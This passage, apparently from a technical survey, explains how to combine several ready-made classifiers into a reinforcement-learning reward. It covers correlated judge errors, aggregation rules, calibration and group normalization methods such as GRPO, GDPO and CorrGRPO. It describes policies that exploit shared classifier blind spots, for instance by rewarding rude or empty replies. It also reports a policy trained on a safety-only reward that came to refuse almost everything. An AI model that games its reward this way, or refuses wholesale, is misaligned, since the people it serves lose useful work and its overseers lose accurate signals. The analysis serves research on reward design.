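They also looked for better small panels, starting from the five or seven most accurate judges. Replacing at most two members made the errors 25% to 56% more varied by the same measure and raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points. The judges they removed ranked among the six most accurate, and the replacements ranked 15th or lower. The accuracy gains are small, but a weaker classifier can evidently help a panel more than a strong one that repeats the other members' errors.

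A panel with few effective votes can still be useful. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labeling for online shops, combined 21 judge configurations whose errors had an average correlation of 0.36. The panel was worth about 2.6 independent votes, but it outperformed every individual judge.

### When every detector must pass a reply

A reward function can also use its detectors as gates, rewarding a reply only if every detector passes it. The important number is then how often all the detectors miss the same bad reply.

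Suppose three toxicity detectors each miss 10% of toxic replies. If the misses are independent, all three miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of them. Now suppose that 5% of toxic replies lie in a blind spot common to all three, and that the other misses are independent. Each detector still misses 10% overall, so outside the blind spot it misses (0.10 − 0.05)/0.95, or about 5.3%. The share that all three miss is

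0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 5.01%

This is 50 times the rate with independent errors, although no detector has become less accurate. Adding more detectors with the same blind spot could never bring the rate below 5%.

With two detectors, the miss rates and the correlation are enough to calculate the overlap. If they miss shares p₁ and p₂ of bad replies, and their misses have correlation r, both miss

p₁p₂ + r · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂))

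The overlap between two classifiers' misses can't exceed the smaller of their miss rates. Gorbett and colleagues measured this overlap for classifiers they built on the internal activations of language models. On average, the less accurate classifier in a pair caught only about 40% of the false statements that the more accurate one had accepted.

*JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) measured how often three small language models all accepted the same false claim when judging without a source. Zhou and Lin made the false claims by changing either a number or a name in true ones. To leave out claims that were too hard, they counted only those that GPT-4o recognized as false. All three judges accepted 15.9% of the claims with a wrong number, 3.13 times the rate expected if their errors were independent. All three accepted 3.1% of the claims with a wrong name, 18.13 times the independent rate.

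The larger ratio goes with the smaller risk because each judge missed few wrong names on its own. A developer should therefore look at the joint miss rate before the ratio. When Zhou and Lin gave the same judges a trusted source, the three never all accepted the same one of these false claims. In the customer-support example, the company should make sure that its detector of unsupported claims receives the relevant help page.

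Correlation has the opposite effect on false alarms. A bad reply gets through only if all three detectors miss it, but a single false alarm is enough to reject a good reply. The table assumes that each detector misses 10% of bad replies and wrongly flags 10% of good ones.

| How the three detectors err | All three miss a bad reply | At least one rejects a good reply |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.1% | 27.1% |
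| On a common 5%, otherwise independently | 5.0% | 19.2% |
| Always on the same replies | 10% | 10% |

Detectors with independent errors catch almost every bad reply, but they also reject more than a quarter of the good ones. If the rule were to reject a reply only when all three flag it, these detectors would reject almost no good replies but miss more than a quarter of the bad ones. The developer has to decide which error is worse before deciding how diverse to make the detectors.

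### Why pairwise correlations are not enough

With three or more detectors, you cannot work out how often all of them fail together, even if you know the joint error rates of every pair exactly. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) proves this with a three-model example. Applied to detectors, the example has four equally common kinds of bad reply and two possible patterns of misses.

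| Kind of bad reply | Missed in pattern 1 by | Missed in pattern 2 by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | A, B and C |
| 2 | A and B | A |
| 3 | A and C | B |
| 4 | B and C | C |

In both patterns, each detector misses half of the bad replies and each pair jointly misses a quarter. Independent errors would overlap at the same rate, so every pairwise correlation is zero. Yet no bad reply gets past all three detectors in pattern 1, while a quarter of them do in pattern 2.

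The same uncertainty affects more realistic detectors. In the earlier example with a common blind spot, each detector missed 10% of toxic replies, and the correlation between any two was 0.47. These figures allow any joint miss rate from about 0.5% to 5.3%, so a developer who knew only the correlations could misjudge the joint miss rate by a factor of ten.

Chen also measured how much this matters for 67 language models answering 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed the same 17 problems, or 5.2%, while two statistical models fitted to the pairwise correlations had predicted 2.1% and 2.3%. Seventeen problems is a small sample, but even the lower end of the 95% confidence interval, 3.0%, is above both predictions. The first statistical model was accurate for pairs of language models but became steadily less accurate as Chen added more.

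The joint failure rate also changed with the form of the task. On a set of multiple-choice science questions, the models never all missed the same question. When Chen removed the answer options and tested 18 models, all 18 failed on the same 10 of 79 questions. A joint failure rate from one kind of test may therefore be a poor predictor of the rate on another.

The joint failure rate limits what any combination can achieve. If every judge gives the wrong answer, no method of choosing among their answers can find the right one. The same holds for scores combined by a weighted average with positive weights, a median or a minimum, because the result always lies between the lowest and highest component scores. If every politeness classifier scores a rude reply at least 0.5 too high, the combined score is also at least 0.5 too high.

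Combining models that rarely all fail together can still give worse results than using the best one alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Models that failed on the same question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so wrong answers often outvoted correct ones.

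### Classifiers of different properties

Combining classifiers doesn't reduce errors on a property that only one of them measures. If the detector of unsupported claims misses 10% of the replies that state a wrong return period, then 10% of those replies get through, however good the toxicity and politeness classifiers are. The rate would be 0.1% if three classifiers all checked for this error and each independently missed 10% of cases.

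False alarms still accumulate when three detectors each check for a different fault. A good reply has to pass all three, so if each detector independently rejects 10% of good replies, at least one will reject a good reply 27.1% of the time. These extra false alarms bring no extra protection against any given fault, because only one detector checks for it.

The comparison is similar for a weighted sum. Suppose an unsupported claim should lower a reply's reward by one point. If the only detector for such claims misses it completely, the whole penalty disappears. If the reward uses the average of three detectors, one complete miss removes only a third of the penalty.

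Errors in different components can cancel in the total, but only by accident. If a reply's politeness score is 0.3 too high and its support score is 0.3 too low, the total is right even though both scores are wrong. Errors in the same direction add up. If J scores each have error variance s² and every pair of errors has correlation r, the variance of the total error is J·s²·(1 + (J − 1)·r). With three scores, this is 3s² when the errors are uncorrelated and 6s² when r = 0.5.

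Two properties overlap in the rude reply about the return period. It scored 0.96 for being non-toxic and 0.88 for politeness, and its total of 2.79 beat the useful reply's 2.76. Suppose a careful reader would have given it 0.40 and 0.10. The errors are 0.56 and 0.78, which together make the total 1.34 too high. Correcting the politeness score alone would lower the total to 2.01, well below the useful reply's.

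### What disagreement reveals

Developers often treat disagreement among classifiers as a warning and agreement as reassurance. To see what disagreement can detect, split each classifier's error into a common part c, which is the same for all J classifiers, and an individual part u_j. If the reply deserves the score q, then

score of classifier j = q + c + u_j

average score = q + c + average of the u's

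Subtracting the second line from the first leaves only u_j minus the average of the u's. The true quality and the common error c both cancel, so the size of c has no effect on the disagreement.

Now measure disagreement as the average squared distance between the scores and their mean. If the common and individual parts are independent and have variances V_c and V_u, then

- variance of the mean error = V_c + V_u/J
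- expected disagreement = ((J − 1)/J) · V_u

If each classifier's error variance is fixed at s² = V_c + V_u, the variance of the mean error and the expected disagreement always add up to s². Closer agreement among the classifiers therefore means a less reliable average. With four classifiers and an error correlation of r = 0.5, the mean error has a variance of 0.625s² and the expected disagreement is 0.375s². If the correlation rises to 0.9, disagreement falls to 0.075s² and the variance of the mean error rises to 0.925s².

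Afrin and Shihab prove a general version of this result in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*. Their formula has an extra term for classifiers that are consistently stricter or more generous than the others on a particular prompt. Such differences increase disagreement without changing which reply to that prompt has the highest average score, so high disagreement doesn't prove that a reward is bad, either.

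Agreement is still useful because it makes large individual errors less likely. When Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on an MNLI item, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 63.1% when at least one dissented. But the unanimous verdicts were still wrong 9.1% of the time, and that rate would have been only about 0.02% if the judges' errors had been independent.

Checking only the disputed cases leaves in place the errors that all the judges share. Zhou and Lin tried consulting a trusted source whenever their three judges disagreed. This policy still accepted 20.1% of the claims with a wrong number, the same share that all three judges had accepted.

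### Why agreement does not show correctness

A more sophisticated analysis of the scores cannot solve this problem. Afrin and Shihab's proof is short. Suppose a reply deserves the quality score q and classifier j makes the error e_j, so that its score is q + e_j. Now choose any quantity h that varies from reply to reply and averages zero over the possible replies to a prompt. Imagine a second situation in which the reply deserves q + h and every classifier's error is e_j − h. The score is then

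(q + h) + (e_j − h) = q + e_j

Every classifier gives every reply the same score in both situations, so any statistic that depends only on the scores is also the same, including their average, their disagreement and the correlations between them. But the error of the average score differs by h. Assuming that the errors average zero doesn't rule out the second situation, because h averages zero and the errors there still do too. The scores alone therefore cannot determine the common error.

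Suppose two politeness classifiers give the rude reply 0.88 and 0.86. Their scores differ by 0.02 whether the reply deserves 0.87, with errors of +0.01 and −0.01, or 0.10, with errors of +0.78 and +0.76. To tell which is the case, the company needs an anchor, such as a human rating, or a further assumption.

*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) explains the scores of several judges through a few hidden factors, one for quality and others for shared preferences such as a liking for long replies. The basic form of the method needs no human labels. Across 12 benchmarks, the method reduced error by up to 26.8% compared with other ways of combining judges. One version assumes that quality is the factor that most strongly influences the judges' scores overall. If every classifier in a reward responded more strongly to length than to quality, this version would treat the length factor as quality.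 Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings where the assumption is doubtful.

Pairs of contradictory statements can also expose some shared errors without labels. Gorbett and colleagues paired statements so that exactly one of each pair was true, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". A classifier that accepts both is wrong about the false one, so two classifiers that accept both share an error. The company could test its detector of unsupported claims the same way, with one reply that allows returns after 30 days and another that rules them out.

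Gorbett and colleagues corrected for the models' tendency to answer yes and found that such contradictions exposed 30% to 78% of the shared errors in the models' own answers, depending on the dataset. For classifiers built on the models' activations, the range was 5% to 77%. In many of the remaining cases, both classifiers accepted the false statement and rejected the true one. Without knowing which statement is true, nobody can distinguish that pattern from two correct answers.

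## Putting scores on one scale and combining them

Ready-made classifiers rarely score on the same range. The three in the customer-support example all score from 0 to 1, but a 0.9 from one may still mean something different from a 0.9 from another. A developer has to choose how to convert the scores to one scale and which formula to use to combine them. Both choices affect which replies the policy learns to write.

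### Differences in range, spread and meaning

A typical classifier first computes an unbounded number, the log-odds, and then converts it to a probability p. The log-odds are log(p/(1 − p)), so a probability of 0.5 corresponds to 0, 0.99 to about 4.6 and 0.999 to about 6.9. Raising a reply's probability from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.4 to its log-odds, while raising it from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 2.3, even though the probability rises by only 0.009. With log-odds as the reward, the policy can therefore gain a lot by polishing replies that the classifier already accepts.

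Reward models trained on human comparisons also produce unbounded scores. *Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO* (2025) describes one whose scores typically lay between −10 and +3. If a developer added such a score to a toxicity probability, the toxicity detector would have almost no effect on which reply ranked first.

Such scores are also meaningful only relative to the scores of other replies to the same prompt. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) explain in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* that adding any fixed number to all the scores for one prompt leaves the model's predictions about human preferences unchanged. So if a reply to one prompt scores 2 and a reply to another prompt scores 1, the first reply isn't necessarily better.

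Even when scores have the same range, their spread affects how much each one counts in a sum. Each score can be written as m + s·z, where m is its mean, s its standard deviation and z the number of standard deviations by which a reply exceeds the mean. The means drop out when replies are compared with each other, so a plain sum weights each z by its s. *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that this gives the largest weight to whichever score varies most. If toxicity scores have a standard deviation of 0.01 and support scores have one of 0.2, a reply that is one standard deviation better supported gains 20 times as much as a reply that is one standard deviation less toxic.

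Two safety classifiers can also differ in what they count as unsafe. Qwen3Guard has a "controversial" label between safe and unsafe. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) gives F1 scores, which balance missed cases against false alarms, for the 4-billion-parameter version. When controversial prompts counted as unsafe, it scored 90.8 on the Aegis dataset and 68.3 on OpenAI's moderation dataset. When they counted as safe, it scored 76.3 and 80.7, respectively. The better way to count them depended on the dataset because the two datasets define harm differently.

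Language-model judges may give very coarse scores. When *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025) asked Llama 3 70B to rate replies between 0 and 1, the model mostly answered 0, 0.5 or 1. The paper got finer scores by asking a yes-or-no question and using the probabilities the model assigned to the two answers. It also had to offer "irrelevant" as a third answer, because the probabilities fluctuated when a rule was unrelated to the reply.

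### Calibration, standardizing and clipping

A classifier is calibrated if, among the replies it scores at 0.8, 80% have the property. To calibrate one, the developer asks people to label a few hundred of the policy's replies and fits a curve from the raw score to the share of positive labels. A common method, Platt scaling, fits two numbers a and b so that the calibrated log-odds equal a times the raw log-odds plus b. Another, isotonic regression, allows any curve that never decreases.

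Calibration gives different classifiers' scores a common meaning, but that meaning holds only on average and only for replies like the labeled ones. Suppose people label 200 replies that the politeness classifier scored near 0.9, and judge 180 of them polite. The score of 0.9 is exactly right for the group, but the 20 impolite replies may all be contemptuous remarks in formal language. If training makes such remarks common, 0.9 becomes far too high. A calibration curve that never goes down also can't reverse the classifier's ranking. If a rude reply had a higher politeness score than a useful one, calibration could at best make their scores equal.

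Standardizing replaces each score with its z-score. It needs no labels, and it stops a score from dominating the combined score just because it varies more. It also discards the absolute level, so if all eight replies to a prompt are rude, the least rude one still gets a positive score. A small spread may also be informative. If toxicity scores hardly vary because almost every reply is harmless, toxicity probably shouldn't determine which reply ranks first, but standardizing gives it as much influence as any other property.

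Bai and colleagues add that standardizing works poorly on lopsided scores. If seven of eight replies pass a yes-or-no check, each passing reply gets about +0.35 and the failing one gets −2.47, equal in size to the other seven combined. Their alternative sorts the replies to a prompt, compresses the gaps between neighboring scores with a logarithm, and spreads the results along a normal curve. This reduces the influence of an outlier, which helps if the outlier is a classifier error but also weakens the penalty for a reply that really is much worse than the rest.

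Clipping replaces every score above a ceiling with the ceiling, and every score below a floor with the floor. The policy then gains nothing by pushing a score into an extreme range where the classifier may have seen few training examples. Clipping also removes differences beyond the limits. With a floor of −3, scores of −9 and −4 both become −3, so the policy gets no reward for improving a reply from −9 to −4.

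### Sums, products, minimums and gates

Suppose three classifiers score one reply (0.99, 0.99, 0.30) and another (0.80, 0.75, 0.70), where higher is better.

| Aggregation rule | First reply | Second reply | Effect of a low score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean: (p₁ + p₂ + p₃)/3 | **0.76** | 0.75 | High scores elsewhere can make up for it |
| Minimum: min(p₁, p₂, p₃) | 0.30 | **0.70** | It alone sets the reward |
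| Product: p₁ · p₂ · p₃ | 0.29 | **0.42** | It shrinks the value of every other score |

A weighted sum gives more important properties larger weights, instead of weighting them all equally as the mean does. It assumes that a point on one property is worth a fixed number of points on another, no matter how bad the reply already is.

Suppose each score is a calibrated probability that a reader would accept the reply on that property. Replies should then be compared by their chance of being acceptable in every respect, which depends on how the possible faults overlap. Each of the three rules corresponds to a different assumption about that overlap. If no two faults ever occur together, the chance is 1 minus the sum of the fault probabilities, which is 28% for the first reply and 25% for the second, and the mean ranks replies in the same order. If the faults are independent, the chance is the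 product of the scores. If they overlap as much as possible, it is the minimum score. The first reply's chance therefore lies between 28% and 30% however its faults overlap, while the second reply's lies between 25% and 70%. The mean prefers the first reply, which is the wrong choice unless the second reply's faults almost never coincide.

The rules also differ in what they require of the scales. Adding a constant to one classifier's scores doesn't change how a sum ranks replies, but it can change how a product ranks them. Doubling one classifier's scores can change the sum's ranking but not the product's. Either change can alter the minimum's ranking. Products also need nonnegative scores, because two bad scores of −2 and −3 would multiply to +6.

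*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward that OpenAI used in training GPT-5, calculated by multiplying a helpfulness score by a safety score, each between 0 and 1. A reply that severely violates the safety policy gets a safety score of 0, so its reward is 0 however helpful it is. A refusal can still earn a high reward, because explaining the refusal and offering safe alternatives raise the helpfulness score. In a controlled comparison with refusal-based training, the new method made replies safer on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses. OpenAI built both scorers for this purpose and also changed the supervised training that came first, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of multiplying the scores.

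The *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026), from a games laboratory at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, sets the reward to the minimum of three checks, each scored 0 or 1. The reply must follow the formatting rules, contain between 1 and 100 characters of speech, and include no sentence too similar to one the role-played character has already spoken. The developers call this a "no-shortcut" mechanism because a good score on one check cannot compensate for failing another. With yes-or-no checks, the minimum equals the product. Both give zero whether a reply fails one check or all three, so the policy gets no reward for partial progress.

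After reinforcement learning with this reward, the larger of the two models improved from 81.8 to 98.5 on a benchmark's length score and from 85.2 to 94.9 on diversity. The reward did not measure consistency with the character or with earlier dialogue. The larger model's consistency with the character barely changed, but its consistency with earlier dialogue fell from 82.4 to 80.5, and the smaller model's fell from 73.2 to 67.5. The reward combined simple rules rather than trained classifiers, so the results show how a strict minimum behaves when its parts are nearly error-free.

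A gate lets one score override the rest. An early example comes from *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models, which used separate reward models for safety and helpfulness:

reward = safety score, if the prompt was tagged as risky or the safety score is below 0.15

reward = helpfulness score, otherwise

On Meta's test set, 89% of the replies that the 0.15 threshold caught were unsafe (precision 0.89), but it missed 45% of the unsafe replies (recall 0.55). When the prompt had no risk tag, the missed replies were scored only on helpfulness. Meta then converted the resulting score to log-odds and standardized it, partly to balance it with the KL penalty.

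On untagged prompts, this gate gives a reply with a safety score of 0.16 the same reward as an equally helpful one with a score of 0.99. A harmless but useless reply with a helpfulness score of 0.05 gets a lower reward than an unsafe one with a safety score of 0.14, because the formula treats the two scores as if they were on the same scale.

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes a gate that avoids the second problem, and it is one of the closest published examples of a reward from ready-made parts. Its developers combined Qwen3Guard with WorldPM, an existing model that scores helpfulness:

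- If Qwen3Guard labels the reply or the reasoning before it unsafe, the reward is the WorldPM score or −10, whichever is lower.
- If the reply is a refusal, the reward is the WorldPM score or −5, whichever is lower.
- Otherwise, the reward is the WorldPM score.

They trained Qwen3-4B with this reward and, for comparison, with one that only required Qwen3Guard to classify the reply and reasoning as safe. They measured safety with two other models to avoid judging the policy by the reward it was trained on. The table shows results with the model's step-by-step reasoning switched off.

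| | Safe, according to Qwen3-235B | Safe, according to WildGuard | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.5% | 64.7% | 12.9% |
| Safety reward only | 99.7% | 100.0% | 96.6% |
| Gated reward | 86.5% | 98.1% | 5.3% |

With safety as the only goal, the policy learned to refuse almost everything. The gate prevented that, but the two evaluators gave different results for how safe the new policy was. Qwen3-235B rejected 13.5% of the policy's replies, and WildGuard rejected 1.9%. The policy, the safety detector and Qwen3-235B all belong to the Qwen3 family, so even the 13.5% figure may leave out errors they share.

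Some rewards mix these methods. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) adds points from Qwen3Guard for safety and for answering legitimate questions, and subtracts 0.4 for each faulty attempt to look up a rule. It sets the whole reward to zero if another model detects that the policy invented the rule.

None of these formulas would fix the customer-support reward. The empty reply about the kettle scored higher than the useful one on every property, so any formula that rewards higher scores will rank it above the useful one. The rude reply beat the useful one when the scores were added, and it still does when we take their minimum (0.88 to 0.85) or their product (0.80 to 0.77).

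### Adding logarithms instead of scores

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues derive an aggregation rule from an explicit goal. They want the policy to write what the starting model would write if someone kept only its good replies. If p is the probability that a reply is good, the target gives each reply a probability proportional to

π_ref(y|x) · p^(1/β)

The optimal policy under the standard objective is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r/β). The two expressions match when r = log p. So if a classifier is trained on yes-or-no labels, the reward should be its log probability, not the probability itself or the log-odds.

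A reward model trained on comparisons doesn't provide p, so Wang and colleagues define a good reply as one that people would prefer to a chosen reference reply. With r_ref as the reference reply's score, the new reward is

u = log sigmoid(r − r_ref), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Subtracting r_ref removes an arbitrary constant that varies by prompt. The sigmoid turns the difference into the probability that people would prefer the reply to the reference. u rises almost one-for-one with r when r is far below r_ref, then levels off toward zero as r climbs above it, so improving an already good reply adds little to u.

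Suppose one reply would beat the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9%. With β = 1, training on the raw reward multiplies the second reply's probability relative to the first by about 10. Training on the transformed reward multiplies it by only 1.01. People would hardly notice the difference between the replies, and a reward model is unlikely to measure it reliably.

To combine several properties, the method adds their transformed scores. A sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, so the total is the log-probability that the reply is good in every respect, provided the judgments are independent. For example, one reply might have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.9, and another 0.45 and 0.99. Their raw log-odds have the same sum, so the raw reward doesn't favor either. The products of their probabilities are 0.81 and 0.45, so the transformed reward favors the first, more balanced reply.

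To test this, Wang and colleagues trained separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness on the HH-RLHF comparisons and used them to train a small PaLM 2 model with PPO. For helpfulness alone, the reference was the estimated 85th percentile of the starting model's scores. For harmlessness alone, it was the score of a stock refusal. When they combined the two, they used the starting model's median score for harmlessness and its 75th percentile for helpfulness. A higher reference makes a property matter for longer during training, so raising it has some of the same effect as raising the property's weight.

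They compared the method with the best of nine weighted sums of raw scores. The transformed reward produced more replies that beat the starting model's median on both properties, in best-of-K selection and in reinforcement learning. The advantage was largest when the policy had moved far from the starting model. In single-property experiments, the transformed reward also reduced two familiar tricks, formatting answers as lists and telling users to consult a professional. Subtracting the reference alone made no difference, and the log-sigmoid without a suitable reference did worse than the raw score.

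The evidence for the combined policies is limited because the larger reward model used to evaluate them was trained on the same preference data as the two smaller models in the reward. It could detect errors specific to the smaller models, but probably not errors in the labels that all three shared. In the single-property experiments, a separately prompted PaLM 2 model also favored the method, which makes the result more convincing.

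The independence assumption requires only that, for a given prompt and reply, the judgment on one property doesn't depend on the judgment on the other. Helpful replies can still be less harmless on average. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the separate scores cannot determine the joint probability without some such assumption.

Toxicity and politeness are clearly not independent, since most insults are both toxic and impolite. In the extreme case, two classifiers estimate the same judgment, so their log probabilities add up to 2 log p and that judgment gets double weight. Suppose reply A has a probability of 0.80 on the duplicated property and 0.90 on being supported, while reply B has 0.90 and 0.75. Multiplying the probabilities ranks A higher if the duplicated property is counted once (0.72 to 0.675), but B higher if it is counted twice (0.61 to 0.58).

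Shared errors distort the combined score further, even if the judgments themselves are independent. The rude reply scores 0.96 for being non-toxic, 2.4 times a careful reader's 0.40, and 0.88 for politeness, 8.8 times the reader's 0.10, so the product is 21 times too high. With β = 1, the optimal policy makes such replies 21 times as likely as it should, relative to correctly scored ones. If the reward were the sum of the probabilities instead, the errors would add 1.34 to it, and the policy would make such replies 3.8 times as likely as it should. Summing logarithms penalizes a detected fault much more heavily than summing probabilities does, so the policy also gains more reward when every classifier misses the fault.

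### How group normalization changes the reward

GRPO changes the combination again after the developer has chosen a formula. Within each group of replies to the same prompt, it converts each reply's total reward R into an advantage, the number that determines how strongly training raises or lowers that reply's probability:

advantage = (R − group mean) / group standard deviation

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Nvidia, shows that adding rewards together before normalizing them within a group can erase the difference between passing one check and passing two. Suppose each prompt gets two replies, and each reply is scored on two pass-or-fail checks worth one point each. In one group, the first reply passes neither check and the second passes one, so the totals are 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.71, which gives advantages of −0.71 and +0.71. In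 another group, the first reply passes neither check and the second passes both, so the totals are 0 and 2. The mean and standard deviation both double, so the advantages are the same as in the first group.

GRPO also doesn't distinguish between replies that reach the same total in different ways. *BalCapRL* (2026) proves that, with the rest of the group fixed, any two sets of scores with the same weighted total produce the same advantage. A polite but unsupported reply can therefore get the same advantage as a supported but rude one.

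Dividing by the standard deviation can also magnify trivial differences. If four replies differ only in their toxicity scores, which are 0.981, 0.982, 0.983 and 0.984, their advantages run from −1.16 to +1.16. Scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 would give the same advantages. Reducing the toxicity detector's weight wouldn't help, because the weight cancels between the numerator and the denominator.

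In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) trained language-model agents to do household tasks in a text simulation, adding a small reward for correctly predicting what they would see next. Whenever every attempt in a group failed, this extra reward could supply most of the variation in the group's rewards. Agents trained with coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 on the extra reward all learned to predict well but completed at most 1% of tasks. When Wang removed only the division by the standard deviation, performance returned to about the level of training without the extra reward.

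Whether to drop the division seems to depend on the rewards. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), dropping it improved the quality and variety of replies when the reward came from a noisy reward model, but made little difference with exact marks on mathematics problems. In a test by Liu and colleagues with two rule-based rewards, the policy trained without the division never learned the required output format. Ready-made classifiers are more like the noisy reward model than exact marks, so a developer should at least try both versions.

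### Normalizing each score separately

GDPO, the method that Liu and colleagues propose, standardizes every component within the group before adding. For component k with score r_k and weight w_k:

A_k = (r_k − group mean of r_k) / group standard deviation of r_k

A = w₁A₁ + … + w_J A_J

A final step standardizes A across the whole training batch, so adding components doesn't make the updates larger. Before that step, the reply that passes one check gets +0.71 and the reply that passes both gets +1.41.

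Liu and colleagues compared GDPO with GRPO on three tasks. In tool calling, they trained Qwen2.5 1.5B to choose the right software function and follow a set format. Averaged over five runs, accuracy was 30.2% with GRPO and 32.8% with GDPO, and the rate of correct formatting was 76.3% and 80.7%. In mathematics, they rewarded correct answers and solutions of at most 4,000 tokens. On AIME competition problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model was right 23.1% of the time after GRPO and 29.4% after GDPO, and 10.8% and 6.5% of its solutions were too long. Its accuracy before this training was 29.8%, so GDPO mostly avoided the loss seen with GRPO. In programming with three rewards, models trained with the two methods passed about the same share of tests, but those trained with GDPO produced fewer bugs and overlong answers.

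They also tried a gate in which a short solution received its length reward only if the answer was correct. With GDPO and a 7-billion-parameter model, this raised AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, but also raised the share of overlong solutions from 0.2% to 12.3%. This kind of gate suits a reward that is easy to earn without doing the main task. In the customer-support example, the company could count the politeness score only when the reply answers the question, but it would first need a reliable way to check that.

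Zhu, Su and Liu (2026), in *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?*, also normalize each reward separately. They combine rule checks with a language-model grader and a similarity score from an existing text encoder, which is closer to building a reward from ready-made parts. They found that these rewards differed in range, in how fast they improved and in the level at which they plateaued.

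Normalizing each score separately still implicitly weights them, as *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) points out. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues, 2026) derives the weights. On each prompt, GDPO in effect multiplies a raw score by w_k divided by that score's standard deviation in the group. A toxicity detector whose scores vary by thousandths therefore gets a very large multiplier, and its random errors count as much as real differences in support.

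### Accounting for correlated scores

Correlated scores cause another problem. If the standardized scores have correlations ρ_jk, the covariance between the total and component k is

w_k + the sum of w_j · ρ_jk over the other components

Suppose all three customer-support scores have a weight of 1, toxicity and politeness have a correlation of 0.8, and neither is correlated with support. The total then has a covariance of 1.8 with both toxicity and politeness, but only 1 with support. The policy learns mostly to sound pleasant, even though the company weighted the scores equally.

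Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, change only the number by which GRPO divides. The variance of the total reward is the sum of all the components' variances and covariances, so a component with large numbers can dominate it. In their example, two of three rewards have a correlation of 0.98, and the third has a correlation of only 0.11 with either. But the third varies on a much larger scale, and its variance of 14.17 makes up 91% of the total variance of 15.55. The close relation between the first two has almost no effect on the result. CorrGRPO therefore replaces each covariance with the corresponding correlation:

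advantage = (R − group mean) / √(sum of all entries in the correlation matrix)

Each component that varies within the group contributes 1 to this sum, plus its correlations with the others. In the example, the divisor falls from 3.94 to 2.32.

Hu and colleagues tested CorrGRPO on programming, tool calling and resistance to malicious instructions hidden in an agent's data. For programming, they trained four sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder on a weighted sum of seven rewards, including whether the code compiled, ran and passed every test. CorrGRPO's average accuracy on four benchmarks was 0.8 to 4.2 percentage points higher than GRPO's. For the largest model, accuracy was 51.5% with CorrGRPO, 48.9% with GDPO and 47.3% with GRPO. On one agent-security benchmark, a combined measure of usefulness and security rose from 31.4% to 47.9% for a 7-billion-parameter model, but only from 57.4% to 58.6% for an 8-billion-parameter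 model.

CorrGRPO changes only the divisor, which is a narrower change than the 91% example might suggest. The numerator stays the same, so the third reward still largely determines which reply in the group does best. The new divisor is the same for every reply to a prompt, so it affects only how much that prompt counts compared with others. CorrGRPO also makes the rewards' units matter again. Multiplying every reward by 10 has essentially no effect on GRPO's advantages, but makes CorrGRPO's 10 times larger.

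Applied to the two-reply example, the formulas give different answers. The table shows the better reply's advantage, before GDPO's final step.

| Method | Passes one check | Passes both checks |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| GDPO | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| CorrGRPO | 0.50 | 0.50 |

CorrGRPO gives no extra credit for the second check because the two checks are perfectly correlated in this group. That makes sense if they come from two copies of one classifier. If they measure separate properties, and the higher-scoring reply really is better on both, GDPO's larger advantage makes more sense. The scores look the same in either case, so the developer has to decide based on how the classifiers were built and on labeled examples.

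A more thorough approach, called whitening, transforms the standardized scores so that they are uncorrelated before adding them. Bai and colleagues used whitening and their method for lopsided scores when training Meituan's LongCat-Flash model, and report better writing and instruction following. Olaleye and colleagues had mixed results with three rewards for tool calling. Whitening combined with normalization over the whole batch produced a higher training reward than GDPO in all seven pairs of runs, but slightly lower accuracy on new problems.

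They also prove that whitening can reverse a reward. With two rewards weighted a and b, the one with the smaller weight gets a negative multiplier when their correlation exceeds 2ab/(a² + b²). For weights of 1 and 0.3, the threshold is 0.55. In a mathematics experiment with these weights, the correlation between accuracy and correct formatting reached about 0.98. Training then pushed the policy away from correct formatting, and the formatting reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13. A developer who whitens the scores of closely related classifiers should check the sign of every multiplier.

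Whitening and CorrGRPO respond to correlations between scores, not between errors, so they discount agreement even when the classifiers are right. Hu and colleagues warn that their method does not correct biased or misspecified rewards. Most of the experiments with GDPO and CorrGRPO took their rewards from exact tests or fixed rules, so they show that better scaling helps when the scores are largely correct.

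The rude reply shows what happens when they are not. Suppose a training group contains only that reply and the useful one. GRPO gives the rude reply an advantage of +0.71. GDPO also gives it +0.71 before its final step, because it scores higher on two of the three properties. CorrGRPO gives it +0.015, which still wrongly favors it, but much less. If the company replaced the two wrong scores with the careful reader's 0.40 and 0.10, all three methods would favor the useful reply.

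## Setting the weights and justifying them

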